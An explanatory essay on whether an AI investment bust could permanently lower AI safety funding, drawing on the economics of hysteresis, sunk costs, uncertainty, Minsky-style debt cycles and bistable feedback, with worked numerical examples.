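# Would an AI investment bust permanently reduce funding for AI safety?

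## What would it mean for AI funding to show hysteresis?

Frontier AI investment is the money that companies and their backers spend on developing the most capable AI models and on the chips and data centres those models need. AI safety funding is much smaller. It comes from donors, governments and AI companies, and it pays for research and institutions meant to reduce harm from advanced AI. A fall in investment could also reduce safety funding, because AI companies pay their safety teams out of revenue and investors' money, some donors hold much of their wealth in technology shares, and officials find spending on AI risks easier to defend while AI looks important.

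AI safety funding would show hysteresis if it fell in an investment bust and did not recover when investment did. More generally, a system shows hysteresis when its present level depends on the past path of whatever drives it, so restoring the cause does not restore the level. No one has measured this directly in AI safety funding. Economists also use the word for several different things, some of which end in full recovery.

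### A magnet and an exporter

The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the term "hysteresis" in 1881. Cross (2014) recounts in *Unemployment* that Ewing twisted magnetised iron and steel wires back and forth and found that their magnetism did not return along the same path when the twist was reversed. A simpler example is a piece of iron in a coil, which becomes a magnet when the current is switched on and keeps some of its magnetism when the current is switched off. Physicists call this remaining magnetism "remanence", and removing it takes a current in the opposite direction.

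*Complex Remanence vs. Simple Persistence*, by Amable, Henry and colleagues, gives an economic example of hysteresis. An exporter enters a foreign market when the exchange rate rises above 40 and leaves when it drops below 20. Suppose the rate is 30 and the firm is outside the market. If the rate climbs to 80 and then falls back to 30, the firm enters and keeps exporting. If the rate then dips to 15 and recovers to 30, the firm leaves and stays out until the rate passes 40. Between 20 and 40, exporting and staying out are both stable (this is called bistability), and which one holds depends on the history of the rate.

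The two thresholds differ because some costs are sunk, meaning they can't be recovered. *Economic Hysteresis with Multiple Inputs* (Göcke 2018) works out the arithmetic for a single firm. Suppose the firm's capital costs 100 and keeps its resale value, starting up costs another 50 that can't be recovered, and closing down costs 20. The firm enters only if it expects future revenue worth more than 150 today. Once in, it leaves only if that value drops below 80, the 100 it would get for its capital minus the 20 cost of closing.

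An industry contains many such firms, each with its own pair of thresholds, so total activity changes smoothly even though each firm's activity jumps. The total still depends on past peaks and troughs in the driver, but in the model that Amable and colleagues use, each one stops having an effect once a larger swing in the same direction exceeds it. A "permanent" reduction in this sense lasts until a strong enough boom raises the driver well past its old value.

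In the same model, if the driver rises and then returns exactly to where it began, activity ends at or above its old level, because some of the firms that entered near the top are still there. For a bust to leave activity lower than it was before the boom, the driver has to fall below its starting value, far enough to push out firms that were already in the market before the boom, and then recover. Cross argues that hysteresis generally works in both directions, so booms can leave lasting benefits, and complains that economists rarely mention this. Nobody has fitted the model to AI safety, but it suggests that a bust would leave funding below its pre-boom level only if it cancelled whatever the boom left behind in trained people and working organisations, and then did further harm.

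### Other things that go by the same name

The best-known use of the word in economics is looser than the exporter's case. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) tried to explain why European unemployment had risen and stayed high. In Britain it rose from an average of 1.9 percent in the 1960s to 12.0 percent in 1985, and in France from 0.9 to 10.7 percent. American unemployment had also risen, to 9.7 percent in 1982, but fell to 7.3 percent by 1985. They favoured the explanation that people with jobs ("insiders") bargain over wages with their own jobs in mind. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession also lose their influence over the bargain. The remaining insiders then have no reason to accept lower wages so that the others can return, and the lower level of employment persists.

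Blanchard and Summers formally define hysteresis by how much of this year's level carries over from the past. If the carry-over coefficients sum to exactly 1, a shock never fades. But in a footnote they say they will also use the term for sums merely close to 1. Over about a century of data, they estimated a yearly coefficient of 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States. At 0.93, half of a shock is gone after nine or ten years and almost nine-tenths after thirty. This is persistence, a slow but eventual recovery. Ten years of it might feel much like permanence to a research field that has lost its funding, but the two call for different responses. A donor can bridge a slow recovery, but if no recovery comes, bridge funding only adds to the cost.

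A coefficient of exactly 1 gives a random walk, in which every shock permanently changes the level. This also differs from what happens to the exporter. *Various Concepts of Hysteresis Applied in Economics* (Göcke, 2002) reserves the term "genuine" hysteresis for cases where sunk costs make a temporary shock switch the system from one branch to another, and notes that economists commonly call random-walk behaviour hysteresis too. *Hysteresis and Economics* (Cross, Grinfeld and Lamba, 2009) calls this common usage unfortunate. Its definition requires that the outcome depend on the driver's history but not on how fast the driver moved.

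Random walks and two-threshold models respond differently to the same shocks. In a random walk, a fall of 50 followed by a rise of 50 cancels out, but with two thresholds the same pair of shocks can leave the exporter out of the market. Amable and colleagues also checked whether the usual statistical test for a random walk would detect threshold hysteresis. They simulated 2,000 series of 100 observations each, using a model input that fluctuated around a fixed average. The test rejected a random walk in 77 percent of the runs. Rejecting a random walk in funding data therefore would not show that hysteresis was absent.

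Path dependence is the broadest of these ideas. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Hysteresis is one of many kinds of path dependence. If safety research clusters in a particular city because an early donor happened to live there, that is path dependence, but it doesn't show whether money returns after a crash.

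### Lower than what?

"Permanently lower" can mean lower than the boom's peak, lower than the trend before the boom, or lower than the yearly amount before the boom. Each standard is harder to meet than the one before it, at least for a field that was growing. The invented figures below show how much the three standards can differ. The driver might be an index of AI share prices, and the trend extends the growth of the first two years.

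| Year | Driver | Pre-boom trend | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 150 | 120 | 180 |
| 4 | 200 | 130 | 300 |
| 5 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| 6 | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| 7 | 100 | 160 | 120 |
| 8 | 100 | 170 | 130 |

By year 8 the driver is back at its pre-boom value. Funding is 130, which is less than half its peak and about a quarter below trend, but 18 percent above its year 2 level of 110. If the gap lasts, the bust has permanently cut funding relative to the peak or the trend, but not relative to the pre-boom level.

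A shortfall from the peak is weak evidence of hysteresis, since the peak may have been a mistake. A shortfall from trend is stronger evidence, and most of the macroeconomic evidence is of this kind. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) surveys it, and its leading example is that output in the advanced economies remained far below its pre-crisis trend for more than a decade after the global financial crisis. Cross reports a study by Cerra and Saxena of crises in 190 countries between 1960 and 2001, in which output ten years later was still about 4 to 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Growing economies eventually pass their old peaks, as Cross also points out, so the lasting loss is easy to overlook.

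If "reduce" means below what the field received before the boom, the claim that an AI bust would permanently reduce safety funding is the strongest of the three. In the table, this would mean funding of, say, 80 in year 8, with the driver at 100 and funding showing no sign of rising. The evidence on national output makes a lasting shortfall from trend believable, but it doesn't settle whether a whole field could shrink below its earlier size and stay there.

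Small choices can change the answer. If the boom is dated from year 4, the pre-boom level is year 3's 180, and the strongest claim is true. Adjusting for inflation can also change the answer. At 3 percent a year, 130 in year 8 buys what about 109 bought in year 2, just under the old level. Anyone comparing funding levels therefore has to state the base year and whether the figures are adjusted for inflation.

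### The test, and why it is hard to run

Following the exporter's two thresholds, one test is whether the driver had to reach a higher value for money to return than the value at which money left. Another is whether funding returned to its earlier level once the driver did. For a total made up of many funders, "left" and "returned" need a marker, such as the point where yearly funding crosses its pre-boom level.

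The second half of the test guards against mistaking a lasting loss for hysteresis. If AI share prices collapse and stay down, and safety funding stays down with them, then funding is simply following its driver. That loss could be permanent and serious without any hysteresis in safety funding. Hysteresis could also occur in two different places, and the remedies would have little in common. Investment might fail to recover after expected profits do, or investment might recover while safety funding stays behind, perhaps because researchers have left or donors have moved on to something else.

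Yearly figures are a coarse test for hysteresis. In the table, funding falls through 110 somewhere between years 5 and 6, while the driver drops from 120 to 60. It rises through 110 between years 6 and 7, while the driver climbs from 60 to 100. The exit threshold could be 70 and the return threshold 95, which would be hysteresis, or both could be 80. Either case fits the figures. Investors don't publish their thresholds either, and Cross and colleagues note that firms treat such trigger values as commercially sensitive.

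More booms and busts would make hysteresis in AI funding easier to detect, but there have been few. Cross lists the shortage of peaks and troughs among the main obstacles to measuring hysteresis even in national economic statistics, and AI has been through far fewer cycles than the British economy. Cerra and colleagues describe how economists spent years disputing whether shocks to American GDP fade slowly or never fade, with the answer depending on how many past periods each model included. With only a handful of yearly observations after a crash, a slow recovery can't be distinguished from a permanent loss.

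Definitions of AI and safety also change over time. A programme classed as artificial intelligence in one decade may be classed as robotics or statistics in the next, and a company can relabel its security or reliability work as safety without hiring anyone. Either change can make funding appear to fall or recover. There is also no second AI industry, unaffected by the bust, to use as a comparison, a problem Cross and colleagues raise about economic "experiments" in general.

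Hysteresis is also hard to identify when several drivers change at once. Göcke's firm, for example, enters when it expects revenue worth more than 150 today. A steady income of 12 a year is worth 200 when the interest rate is 6 percent but only 133 when it is 9 percent. Suppose a crash wipes out the income and a recovery brings it back to 12, but interest rates have meanwhile risen from 6 to 9 percent. An investor who entered before will now stay out. An observer watching only revenue would call this hysteresis, because revenue recovered and investment did not, but an investor with no history would have made the same choice. Göcke combines the separate drivers into one, the present value of the investment, which works for a firm with a revenue forecast. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund safety research has no such figure, so the analyst must track donors' wealth, company budgets and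 political interest separately, and check that all of them have recovered before attributing a lasting drop in funding to hysteresis.

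## Why might investors and funders stay away after conditions recover?

An investor who left AI during a crash could have good reason to stay out after profits recovered, regardless of what other investors did. In Göcke's example, sunk costs alone give a firm such a reason. The example leaves out uncertainty about the future, which can turn a small gap between the firm's thresholds for entering and leaving a market into a large one.

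### Entry and exit when prices are uncertain

The economist Avinash Dixit worked out the effect in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). In his model, a firm can produce one unit a year at a running cost of w. Starting costs k, which the firm can't get back, and closing costs l. If the firm closes, it has to pay k again to return. It discounts future money at a yearly rate of r.

Suppose first that the firm expects today's price to last forever. It enters if the price covers the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, w + rk. It leaves if the price drops below w − rl, the running cost minus the interest it saves by putting off the exit cost l. With w = 1, k = 4, l = 0 and r = 0.025, the firm enters above 1 + 0.025 × 4 = 1.1 and leaves below 1.0. The gap is only 0.1, even though the entry cost equals four years of running costs.

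Dixit then let the price move at random, with no trend and a volatility of 10 percent a year (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes). With the same costs, the firm now enters at about 1.47 and leaves at about 0.77. It waits to enter until the price is a third higher than the level at which entry would be profitable without this uncertainty, and it stays until its losses reach almost a quarter of its running cost. Once it leaves, the price has to rise by about 92 percent before the firm returns.

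Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, explains this by comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option. Waiting is valuable because time brings information. Suppose the same firm faces a simpler world, where the price is 1.1 this year and will then move permanently to either 1.3 or 0.9, with each equally likely. If the firm enters now, it pays 4, earns 0.1 this year and has an even chance of later profits worth 12 today. If the price falls, it closes at no cost. Its expected gain is 2.1. If it instead waits a year and enters only if the price has risen, it gives up the 0.1 but avoids the entry cost if the price falls. Its expected gain is then about 4.05, nearly twice as much as from entering now.

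A loss-making firm stays open for the same reason. Suppose the price is 0.9 now and from next year it will be permanently either 1.1 or 0.7. Staying in the market loses the firm 0.1 this year but gives it an even chance of profits worth 4, so staying is worth 1.9. Leaving is worth only about 0.05, because the firm would have to pay the entry cost again to collect those profits, which would use up nearly all of them.

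Dixit's equations also show how much the assumptions matter. The table uses the same values of w, l and r as before. The case with an entry cost of 4 and volatility of 10 percent is Dixit's own, and the other two cases with uncertainty come from solving the same equations with different inputs.

| Entry cost (k) | Yearly volatility | Enters above | Leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1.10 | 1.00 |
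| 4 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | none | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 1.17 | 0.87 |

Cutting the entry cost by nine-tenths cuts the gap by only a little more than half, from 0.70 to 0.30. A firm or funder that is uncertain enough about the future can therefore behave this way without enormous sunk costs. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which covers a broader class of random processes, confirms that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but finds that the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty the firm faces.

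### What could an AI company get back?

Applying the model to AI requires deciding which costs to include in k, which is a matter of judgment rather than measurement. *Sunk costs, extensive R&D subsidies and permanent inducement effects* (Arqué-Castells and Mohnen, 2012) lists general costs of starting research and development (R&D). Companies often have to set up a new department, hire and train researchers, and buy machinery, and they generally can't recover the money.

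Chips are the large expense that a frontier AI company can most easily recover, since it can sell them or rent them out. But the most likely buyers are other AI companies and cloud providers, which would also be cutting back in an industry-wide bust. Resale prices would be low when the company needed to sell, so more of the cost would be sunk than it appeared during the boom. Newer chips also reduce the value of old ones. A company that sold its chips and returned three years later would probably have to buy a different generation.

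A company can't resell the computing power and electricity it uses to train a model. The model can earn revenue, but only until better ones replace it, so a company that stopped training for a few years would have to pay much of the training cost again. A company also loses what it spent on recruiting a researcher when that researcher leaves. It may be able to rehire the same people cheaply if they stayed in the field and live nearby, but otherwise it may not be able to rehire them at all. It also can't sell its reputation with customers, and closing down might well destroy that reputation.

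In the model, investors pay to start a company during the boom, when expected revenue passes the upper threshold. When revenue falls below running costs, they don't immediately close it, because they would lose everything they couldn't resell and would have to pay it again to return. If the slump is deep enough, or the money runs out, they close it anyway. When revenue recovers to its old level, the investors would have kept an existing company open, but they wait to start a new one because they would have to pay the full cost of building it and have just learned how far revenue can fall.

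This argument is weaker for a company that shrinks without closing, because it keeps many of its researchers, its software and its customers, and can expand again without paying the whole entry cost. Costs that are sunk for one company also may not be sunk for the industry, since a newcomer can hire a failed company's researchers and buy its chips at a discount. In that case, the bust has lowered the cost of entry for the next investor.

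In theory, research can be an exception. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a firm that pays for research until, at some random moment, it makes a discovery and sells the patent. A discovery during a slump uses up the firm's one chance to sell at a higher price. When sunk costs are small and discovery is likely to come quickly, this firm, unlike Dixit's, does best to stop research while it still expects a profit and resume when the market improves. But Weeds assumes that the firm has no actual or potential competitors. A frontier AI company that paused to wait for a better market could lose that market to a rival, so the exception probably matters little in frontier AI.

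### What would a safety research group lose?

A safety research group has much smaller sunk costs. It can rent computing power instead of buying chips, and its main expenses are salaries. It can't recover the time spent finding and training researchers, or the trust it has built with funders and with the AI companies whose models it studies. As an illustration, if rebuilding the team and this trust cost about five months of the group's budget, k would be roughly 0.4 times the yearly running cost, and the last row of the table would apply, with thresholds of 1.17 and 0.87.

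A nonprofit group also sells nothing, so the "price" in the model must represent what funders will pay each year for its work. In a slump, Dixit's firm runs at a loss because it expects to make the money back, but a nonprofit usually can't do this. A research group with six months of reserves closes when they run out, however valuable it would be to wait. Its lower threshold is therefore close to its running cost, while the cost of starting again is the same as before. A short funding gap could close groups that a patient investor would have kept funding.

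A foundation that starts funding AI safety has to hire grantmakers who understand the field, get to know the researchers and persuade its board. If it closes the programme and the grantmakers leave, it has to do most of that again to return, and a board that is unsure whether AI will matter as much as people said during the boom has reason to delay the decision. A donor who has only become poorer can make smaller grants, keep the staff and increase the grants later without repeating that work. If this is right, closing programmes does more lasting harm than cutting them by the same total amount.

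### Slower reactions when uncertainty is high

A crash would also make the future harder to predict. Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, reports that uncertainty rises by 50 to 100 percent in recessions and by 100 to 200 percent after major political and economic shocks. He simulated a firm that pays a cost each time it changes its R&D spending, in proportion to the size of the change. The cost represents the expense of hiring and firing scientists and of buying and reselling equipment. The firm leaves its spending alone while business conditions stay within a range Bloom calls a zone of inaction. Higher uncertainty widens this zone and also makes the firm respond less when conditions move outside it, which is called the "caution effect".

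When uncertainty is higher, a firm raises or cuts its R&D spending by less than it otherwise would. This caution would therefore protect research budgets early in an AI bust but hold them down in the recovery.

The zone of inaction can produce hysteresis. A firm that cut its R&D in a slump may keep it low after conditions return to their old level if that level is inside the zone, even if uncertainty never changed. High uncertainty widens the zone further, which is the caution effect. In Bloom's model, uncertainty drifts back to its average, so this widening is temporary. Bloom calls the effect persistence and does not claim that the reduction is permanent.

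The result also assumes that the cost of changing R&D rises in proportion to the change. If it rises with the square of the change, the effects of uncertainty almost disappear, and Bloom notes that the literature had no structural estimates of these costs. Figures for American manufacturers in the 1990s fit his account. The correlation between a firm's R&D rates two years apart was 0.69, compared with 0.27 for investment rates and 0.08 for sales growth. But R&D rates would also be persistent if firms never considered changing their research plans.

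The evidence on capital investment is more direct. In *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Bond (2006) studied a panel of manufacturing firms and found that a rise in uncertainty from the lower to the upper quartile typically halves the first-year response of investment to a change in demand. If AI companies behave similarly, spending on chips and data centres would lag well behind the first signs of recovery after a crash.

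### Spanish firms and temporary subsidies

Arqué-Castells and Mohnen came closer than any of these models to measuring two thresholds in research spending. Using yearly survey data on 2,621 Spanish manufacturing firms between 1998 and 2009, they asked what share of a firm's R&D costs a subsidy would have to cover for the firm to start doing R&D, and what share for it to continue. In their model, a firm that stops for even one year has to pay the entry cost again.

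Unusually, the survey also identified firms that had sought outside funding and failed to get it. There were 503 such cases. The firm did R&D anyway in 72 percent of them, didn't start in 24 percent, and stopped existing R&D in 4 percent. Subsidies evidently made a difference to some firms, but most rejected applicants did R&D without one.

Arqué-Castells and Mohnen estimated that a firm that did R&D in one year was 37 percent more likely to do it in the next than a firm that hadn't, after accounting for differences between the firms. From this they inferred that the level of R&D spending at which it is worthwhile for a firm to continue was about 20 percent lower than the level at which it is worthwhile to start. The gap roughly doubled in one check that excluded firms with unusually large subsidies.

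They then sorted Spanish manufacturers by the support they would need. About 70 percent needed a subsidy both to start R&D and to continue, 5 percent needed none, and 25 percent needed one only to start. More than half of that last group were already doing R&D. A single subsidy could in principle turn the rest, about 10 percent of all manufacturers, into lasting R&D performers. They estimated that €110 million in one-time subsidies would produce about €453 million of R&D a year. Arque-Castells, in *Persistence in R&D Performance and its Implications for the Granting of Subsidies*, found a similar share of such firms, 9 percent, using data from the same years.

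This looks like hysteresis working in a field's favour, with temporary funding paying the entry cost and the research continuing after the funding ends. But the journal version qualifies the word "permanent" in the title. Arqué-Castells and Mohnen (2015) simulated a one-off subsidy and found that it substantially raised both the number of firms doing R&D and the average amount they spent, but that the effect "totally fades away after seven years". Firms have bad years for unrelated reasons, and each bad year pushes some of them out of R&D. Arqué-Castells and Mohnen also found that the fixed costs of doing R&D were substantially higher than the sunk costs of starting it, and that fixed costs were the obstacle for many more firms.

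So each firm can have two thresholds, and therefore show hysteresis, while the total shows only persistence and drifts back to where it was. After a bust, the total might likewise drift back up as some of the firms that dropped out have a good year and start again. Arqué-Castells and Mohnen simulated a temporary gain, not a temporary cut, so their seven-year figure isn't a forecast of how long that would take. Still, their result counts against the idea that sunk costs alone would keep a field small permanently once conditions had recovered for all its funders.

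*Estimating Dynamic R&D Demand* (Peters, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) also found that the cost of continuing R&D matters more than the cost of starting it. In high-tech industries, a 20 percent cut in the fixed cost of continuing R&D raised the probability that a firm invests in it by an average of 7 percentage points after five years. A similar cut in the cost of starting had very little effect, because it drew in new firms but also led some existing ones to stop. Dixit's model would predict this, since a firm that can restart cheaply loses less by stopping.

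### When a boom leaves something behind

Sunk costs can sustain funding after a boom as well as discourage it after a bust. A company that built a safety team when revenue was growing has already paid to recruit and train it, so it may keep the team even if revenue falls below the level at which it would have started one. Likewise, a foundation with experienced AI safety staff may keep making grants after the enthusiasm that created the programme has passed.

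This probably protects company teams better than independent groups. Some company teams do work their company needs to sell its products, such as testing models for misuse, so they might resemble the Spanish firms that needed help only to start. A nonprofit with no product to sell resembles the 70 percent that needed help both to start and to continue. Money from the boom can pay its entry cost and so reduce what it needs later, but someone must still pay salaries every year.

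*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies a much larger case than the Spanish subsidies. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American government's wartime research agency, funded inventions only temporarily, but the money set off clusters of technology firms across the country, and the effects on those places lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies the agency had funded. Sunk costs at individual firms don't seem to explain effects that lasted so much longer than seven years. Gross and Sampat attribute them to agglomeration, in which firms and inventors benefit from being near one another, so each one that arrives or stays gives others a reason to do the same.

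## Can boom and bust be two stable states of the same market?

The kind of feedback that sustained Gross and Sampat's technology clusters can also act on a whole market. If investors put money into AI largely because other investors do, a high level of investment may sustain itself, and so may a low level, because no investor wants to go first. These two stable levels can exist without sunk costs. A crash could push investment from the high level to the low one and leave it there even after profits and interest rates had recovered. But feedback can also produce a cycle in which each bust creates the conditions for the next boom, in which case investment would recover with time. Economists have built models of both stable levels and cycles from the same theory, Hyman Minsky's account of how good times lead to bad debts.

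### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that capitalist economies generate their own crises. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers by how well their income covers their debts. A hedge borrower can pay both the interest and the principal due from its income. A speculative borrower can pay only the interest, so it has to keep replacing old loans with new ones. A Ponzi borrower can't pay even the interest from its income, so it must borrow more or sell assets. The term comes from a swindler's name, but a Ponzi borrower may be honest, like a company building something that won't earn money for years.

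A borrower can move from one group to another without changing its business or borrowing more. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year before paying their lenders, and the interest rate is 8 percent. One owes 40 and must repay 5 of it this year, so it needs 8.2 in total and is a hedge borrower. The other owes 100 and must repay 20. It can pay the 8 in interest but not the 20, so it is speculative. If the rate rises to 12 percent, the first company needs 9.8 and can still pay. The second now owes 12 in interest, more than it earns, and has become a Ponzi borrower.

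Minsky argued that an economy of mostly hedge borrowers tends to settle down after a disturbance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify it. He also argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy from the first condition to the second. Bankers profit by inventing new ways to lend. Investment also seems justified for a while. In the simplest version of Minsky's model, total profits equal total investment, so as long as companies keep investing, they earn the profits that repay their earlier loans. They keep investing because they and their bankers expect more investment in the future.

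The process can reverse quickly. If a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers and existing Ponzi borrowers lose their net worth. Borrowers short of cash have to sell assets, and when many sell at once, prices collapse. Minsky thought that companies were more likely to be hedge borrowers if they relied more on equity, which carries no fixed payments. How far his theory applies to an AI boom therefore depends on how much of the spending is borrowed money.

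Minsky described this in prose, which leaves open what happens after the collapse. He evidently expected recoveries, since he wrote about business cycles, but he also gave governments much of the credit for limiting the damage.

### A model that comes back to its starting point

Buchner (2025), in *An Analysis of Pseudo-Goodwin Cycles in a Wage-Led Minsky Model*, examines a very simple version with only two variables. Output is y, and f is financial fragility, meaning firms' debt relative to their income:

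dy/dt = y(1 − f)

df/dt = f(py − 1)

Output grows while fragility is below 1 and shrinks while it is above 1. Fragility rises when output is above 1/p, because firms and banks become optimistic in good times and build up debt, and falls when output is below 1/p. Suppose p = 1 and, as in Buchner's example, output starts at 0.6 and fragility at 0.5. Output grows at first because fragility is low, and fragility starts to rise once output passes 1. When fragility also passes 1, output starts to shrink, but fragility keeps rising until output drops below 1. Fragility then falls, and output eventually grows again. Solving the equations shows that output swings between about 0.41 and 1.99 and repeatedly returns to exactly 0.6. Biologists use the same equations for prey and predators, with output corresponding to the prey and fragility to the predators.

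In this model, a sudden drop in output permanently moves the economy onto a wider or narrower loop. But average output over a full loop is 1/p on every loop, so the crash changes only the size of the swings. If AI investment behaved like this, a bust would be the low part of a cycle.

Small changes to the equations destroy the closed loops. Buchner adds an effect of wages on demand. At a strength of 0.03, the loops become outward spirals that grow until the model breaks down, and at −0.01 they become inward spirals that end at a steady level. *Endogenous Cycles in a Keen-Goodwin Model with Minsky Debt* (Albarrán-García, Alvarez-Ramírez and García-Azpeitia, 2026) studies a larger model that has a family of such loops when the interest rate is zero, and finds that a small positive rate can replace the family with a single cycle. None of these results involves two levels at which the economy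 could settle.

### A model with a good outcome and a collapse

The economist Steve Keen published the larger model in 1995. Its three variables are wages as a share of output (ω), the employment rate (λ) and firms' debt as a multiple of yearly output (d). Wages rise faster when employment is high. Firms invest a share κ(π) of output, which increases with their profit share after wages and interest, π = 1 − ω − rd, where r is the interest rate. When profits are high, firms invest more than they earn and borrow the difference. The economy grows at κ(π)/ν − δ, where ν is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

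Grasselli and Costa Lima (2012) showed in *An analysis of the Keen model for credit expansion, asset price bubbles* that this economy can have two stable outcomes. With their numbers, the good outcome has about 97 percent employment, debt equal to 7 percent of a year's output and growth of 4.5 percent a year. In the bad one, wages and employment fall to zero while debt grows without limit relative to output. In two runs with the same wage share and the same small initial debt, the economy reached the good outcome when employment started at 75 percent but collapsed when it started at 70 percent, though only after a long rise in output financed by debt.

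The collapse sustains itself because interest payments use up profits, so firms cut investment, output shrinks, and debt rises further relative to output. The collapse is stable whenever the interest rate exceeds the growth rate the economy would have in that state. In the example, the interest rate is 3 percent and that growth rate is about −1.2 percent. Higher initial debt also leaves fewer combinations of wages and employment from which the economy can reach the good outcome, so a heavily indebted economy can collapse after a shock it would have survived with less debt.

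Grasselli and Costa Lima then let firms borrow to speculate on existing assets. If speculation grows faster than the economy at the good outcome, that outcome stops being stable. In their example, speculation grows at 4.9 percent and the economy at 4.5 percent, which is enough for a temporary boom to end in collapse. This is closer to Minsky's view that calm is itself dangerous, but only the collapse remains stable, so the model no longer has two stable states.

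The collapse in the Keen model is more final than any real collapse, so the model supports the idea of a permanent bust less strongly than it seems to. Its equations don't let firms default on their debts and start again, or let new firms enter without old debts. In *A note on Keen's model*, Ierley (2013) analysed a version with nine variables and found only two long-run outcomes, stable growth and terminal collapse. Ierley conceded that the model is incomplete because real economies eventually recover, and suggested adding finance from shareholders.

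Public money can also remove the bad outcome. Costa Lima, Grasselli and colleagues (2014), in *Destabilizing a stable crisis*, added a government that taxes firms and pays them subsidies, which increase as employment falls. If the subsidies are large enough when employment is close to zero, the collapse is no longer stable, and employment can't stay near zero indefinitely, however bad the starting point. The proof doesn't establish how long the recovery takes or how complete it is.

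*From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)* (Grasselli and Nguyen Huu, 2026) includes a stock market in which crashes become more likely as speculative borrowing grows, and banks that charge more for loans when markets are turbulent. Its simulations range from stable growth to repeated booms and busts. Whether the economy absorbs a crash or enters a self-reinforcing contraction depends on how strongly the banks react. The same family of models can thus produce a steady state, a cycle or a permanent collapse, depending on what the modeller includes.

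### Investors who follow the crowd

Feedback could also come from sources other than borrowing. Lamba (2012), in *The Transition from Brownian Motion to Boom-and-Bust Dynamics*, simulated 1,000 investors who each either own an asset or don't. Each investor has one threshold above the current price and one below it, both between 5 and 25 percent away, and switches when the price reaches either. Every switch nudges the price, which can set off other switches. For investors in the minority, both thresholds also move towards the current price, making them quicker to switch. The speed of this movement measures the strength of herding.

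Without herding, the market stays roughly balanced and the price follows the news, but herding produces long quiet periods that end in sudden mass reversals. Lamba put a realistic herding strength at about 100, assuming that an investor outnumbered three to one would give in after about 80 trading days. In the simulations, even a strength of 20 was enough to put nearly all investors on the same side at some point.

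When Lamba reduced the flow of outside news towards zero, the market settled with almost everyone in or almost everyone out, which looks like bistability. With a normal flow of news, the market kept switching between these states. These investors also choose new thresholds around the current price after buying or selling, so someone who sold in a crash isn't waiting for the old price to come back, as Göcke's firm is. Herding by itself therefore explains sudden collapses better than permanent ones.

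### A worked example with two states

A single equation is enough to show how a market could get stuck. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI. Let x be the level of investment and a be outside money, meaning money that arrives however the market is doing:

dx/dt = a − 0.55x + x²/(1 + x²)

The middle term is money leaving the market as investors withdraw or equipment wears out. The last term is the feedback, which adds only 0.01 at an investment level of 0.1 because a tiny market attracts little notice. It adds 0.2 at a level of 0.5 and 0.5 at a level of 1, but never more than 1, because investors eventually run out of money or of things to fund.

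When a is 0.06, investment can be stable at about 0.15 or about 1.12. A third balance point, near 0.66, is unstable. Investment grows towards 1.12 if it starts slightly above that point and shrinks towards 0.15 if it starts slightly below. Outside money alone would support 0.11 at either level, so most of the investment at the high level depends on the feedback.

If outside money rises past about 0.083, the low level disappears and investment jumps up. If it falls below about 0.047, the high level disappears and investment collapses. Restarting the boom therefore takes about three-quarters more outside money than there was when the boom ended. The table shows two markets going through the same events, with each value of a lasting long enough for investment to settle.

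| Period | Outside money (a) | Investment, if low before the boom | Investment, if high before the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.12 |
| Boom | 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Bust | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Recovery | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

How long a drop in outside money lasts matters a great deal, because this market adjusts slowly, whereas the exporter reacts to the exchange rate at once. If a falls from 0.06 to 0.04, investment takes about 44 units of time to fall from 1.12 to the tipping point at 0.66. Even if outside money stopped completely, the fall would take about 9 units. With neither feedback nor outside money, investment would halve in 1.3 units. If outside money returns before investment has passed the tipping point, the market recovers fully. Cross and colleagues use a definition of hysteresis in which the speed of the driver makes no difference. That definition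 fits this market only when outside money changes slowly.

A panic can cause a bust faster. If investors suddenly withdraw a little over two-fifths of the money invested in the high state, investment drops below 0.66 and keeps falling, even though outside money hasn't changed.

These results also depend on the feedback being strong relative to the rate at which money leaves. If that rate is above about 0.65, instead of the 0.55 used here, each amount of outside money gives only one level of investment, so there is no hysteresis. If it is below 0.5, investment can stay high even with no outside money. Two-way jumps like those in the table happen only in the narrow range between these rates, and no one knows what the rate is for AI investment.

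### Which state came before the boom?

In the market that started low, the bust returns investment to its pre-boom level. That is a fall of nearly 90 percent from the peak, which anyone who entered the field during the boom would experience as a disaster. The market that started high ends 87 percent below its pre-boom level, even though outside money has fully recovered. In a milder bust, with outside money falling only to 0.05, investment would have fallen to 1.00 and then climbed back to 1.12, a large permanent gain for the market that started low.

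Bistability alone therefore supports the claim that funding would fall permanently below its pre-boom level only if the field was already in the high state before the boom. Whether it was may depend on the year chosen as the pre-boom baseline. A year when the field was small and relied on a few committed backers suggests the low state, while a later year, when the field's growth was already attracting recruits and new funders, might suggest the high one.

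The equation could describe safety funding as well as frontier AI investment. Some feedback is plausible, because donors find it easier to give to a field that has experienced researchers and grantmakers, and people train for a field that has jobs. Outside money would then include gifts from people who became rich from AI, so it would fall in a crash. But safety funding might instead have no feedback of its own and follow AI investment, staying low as long as investment was stuck in its low state.

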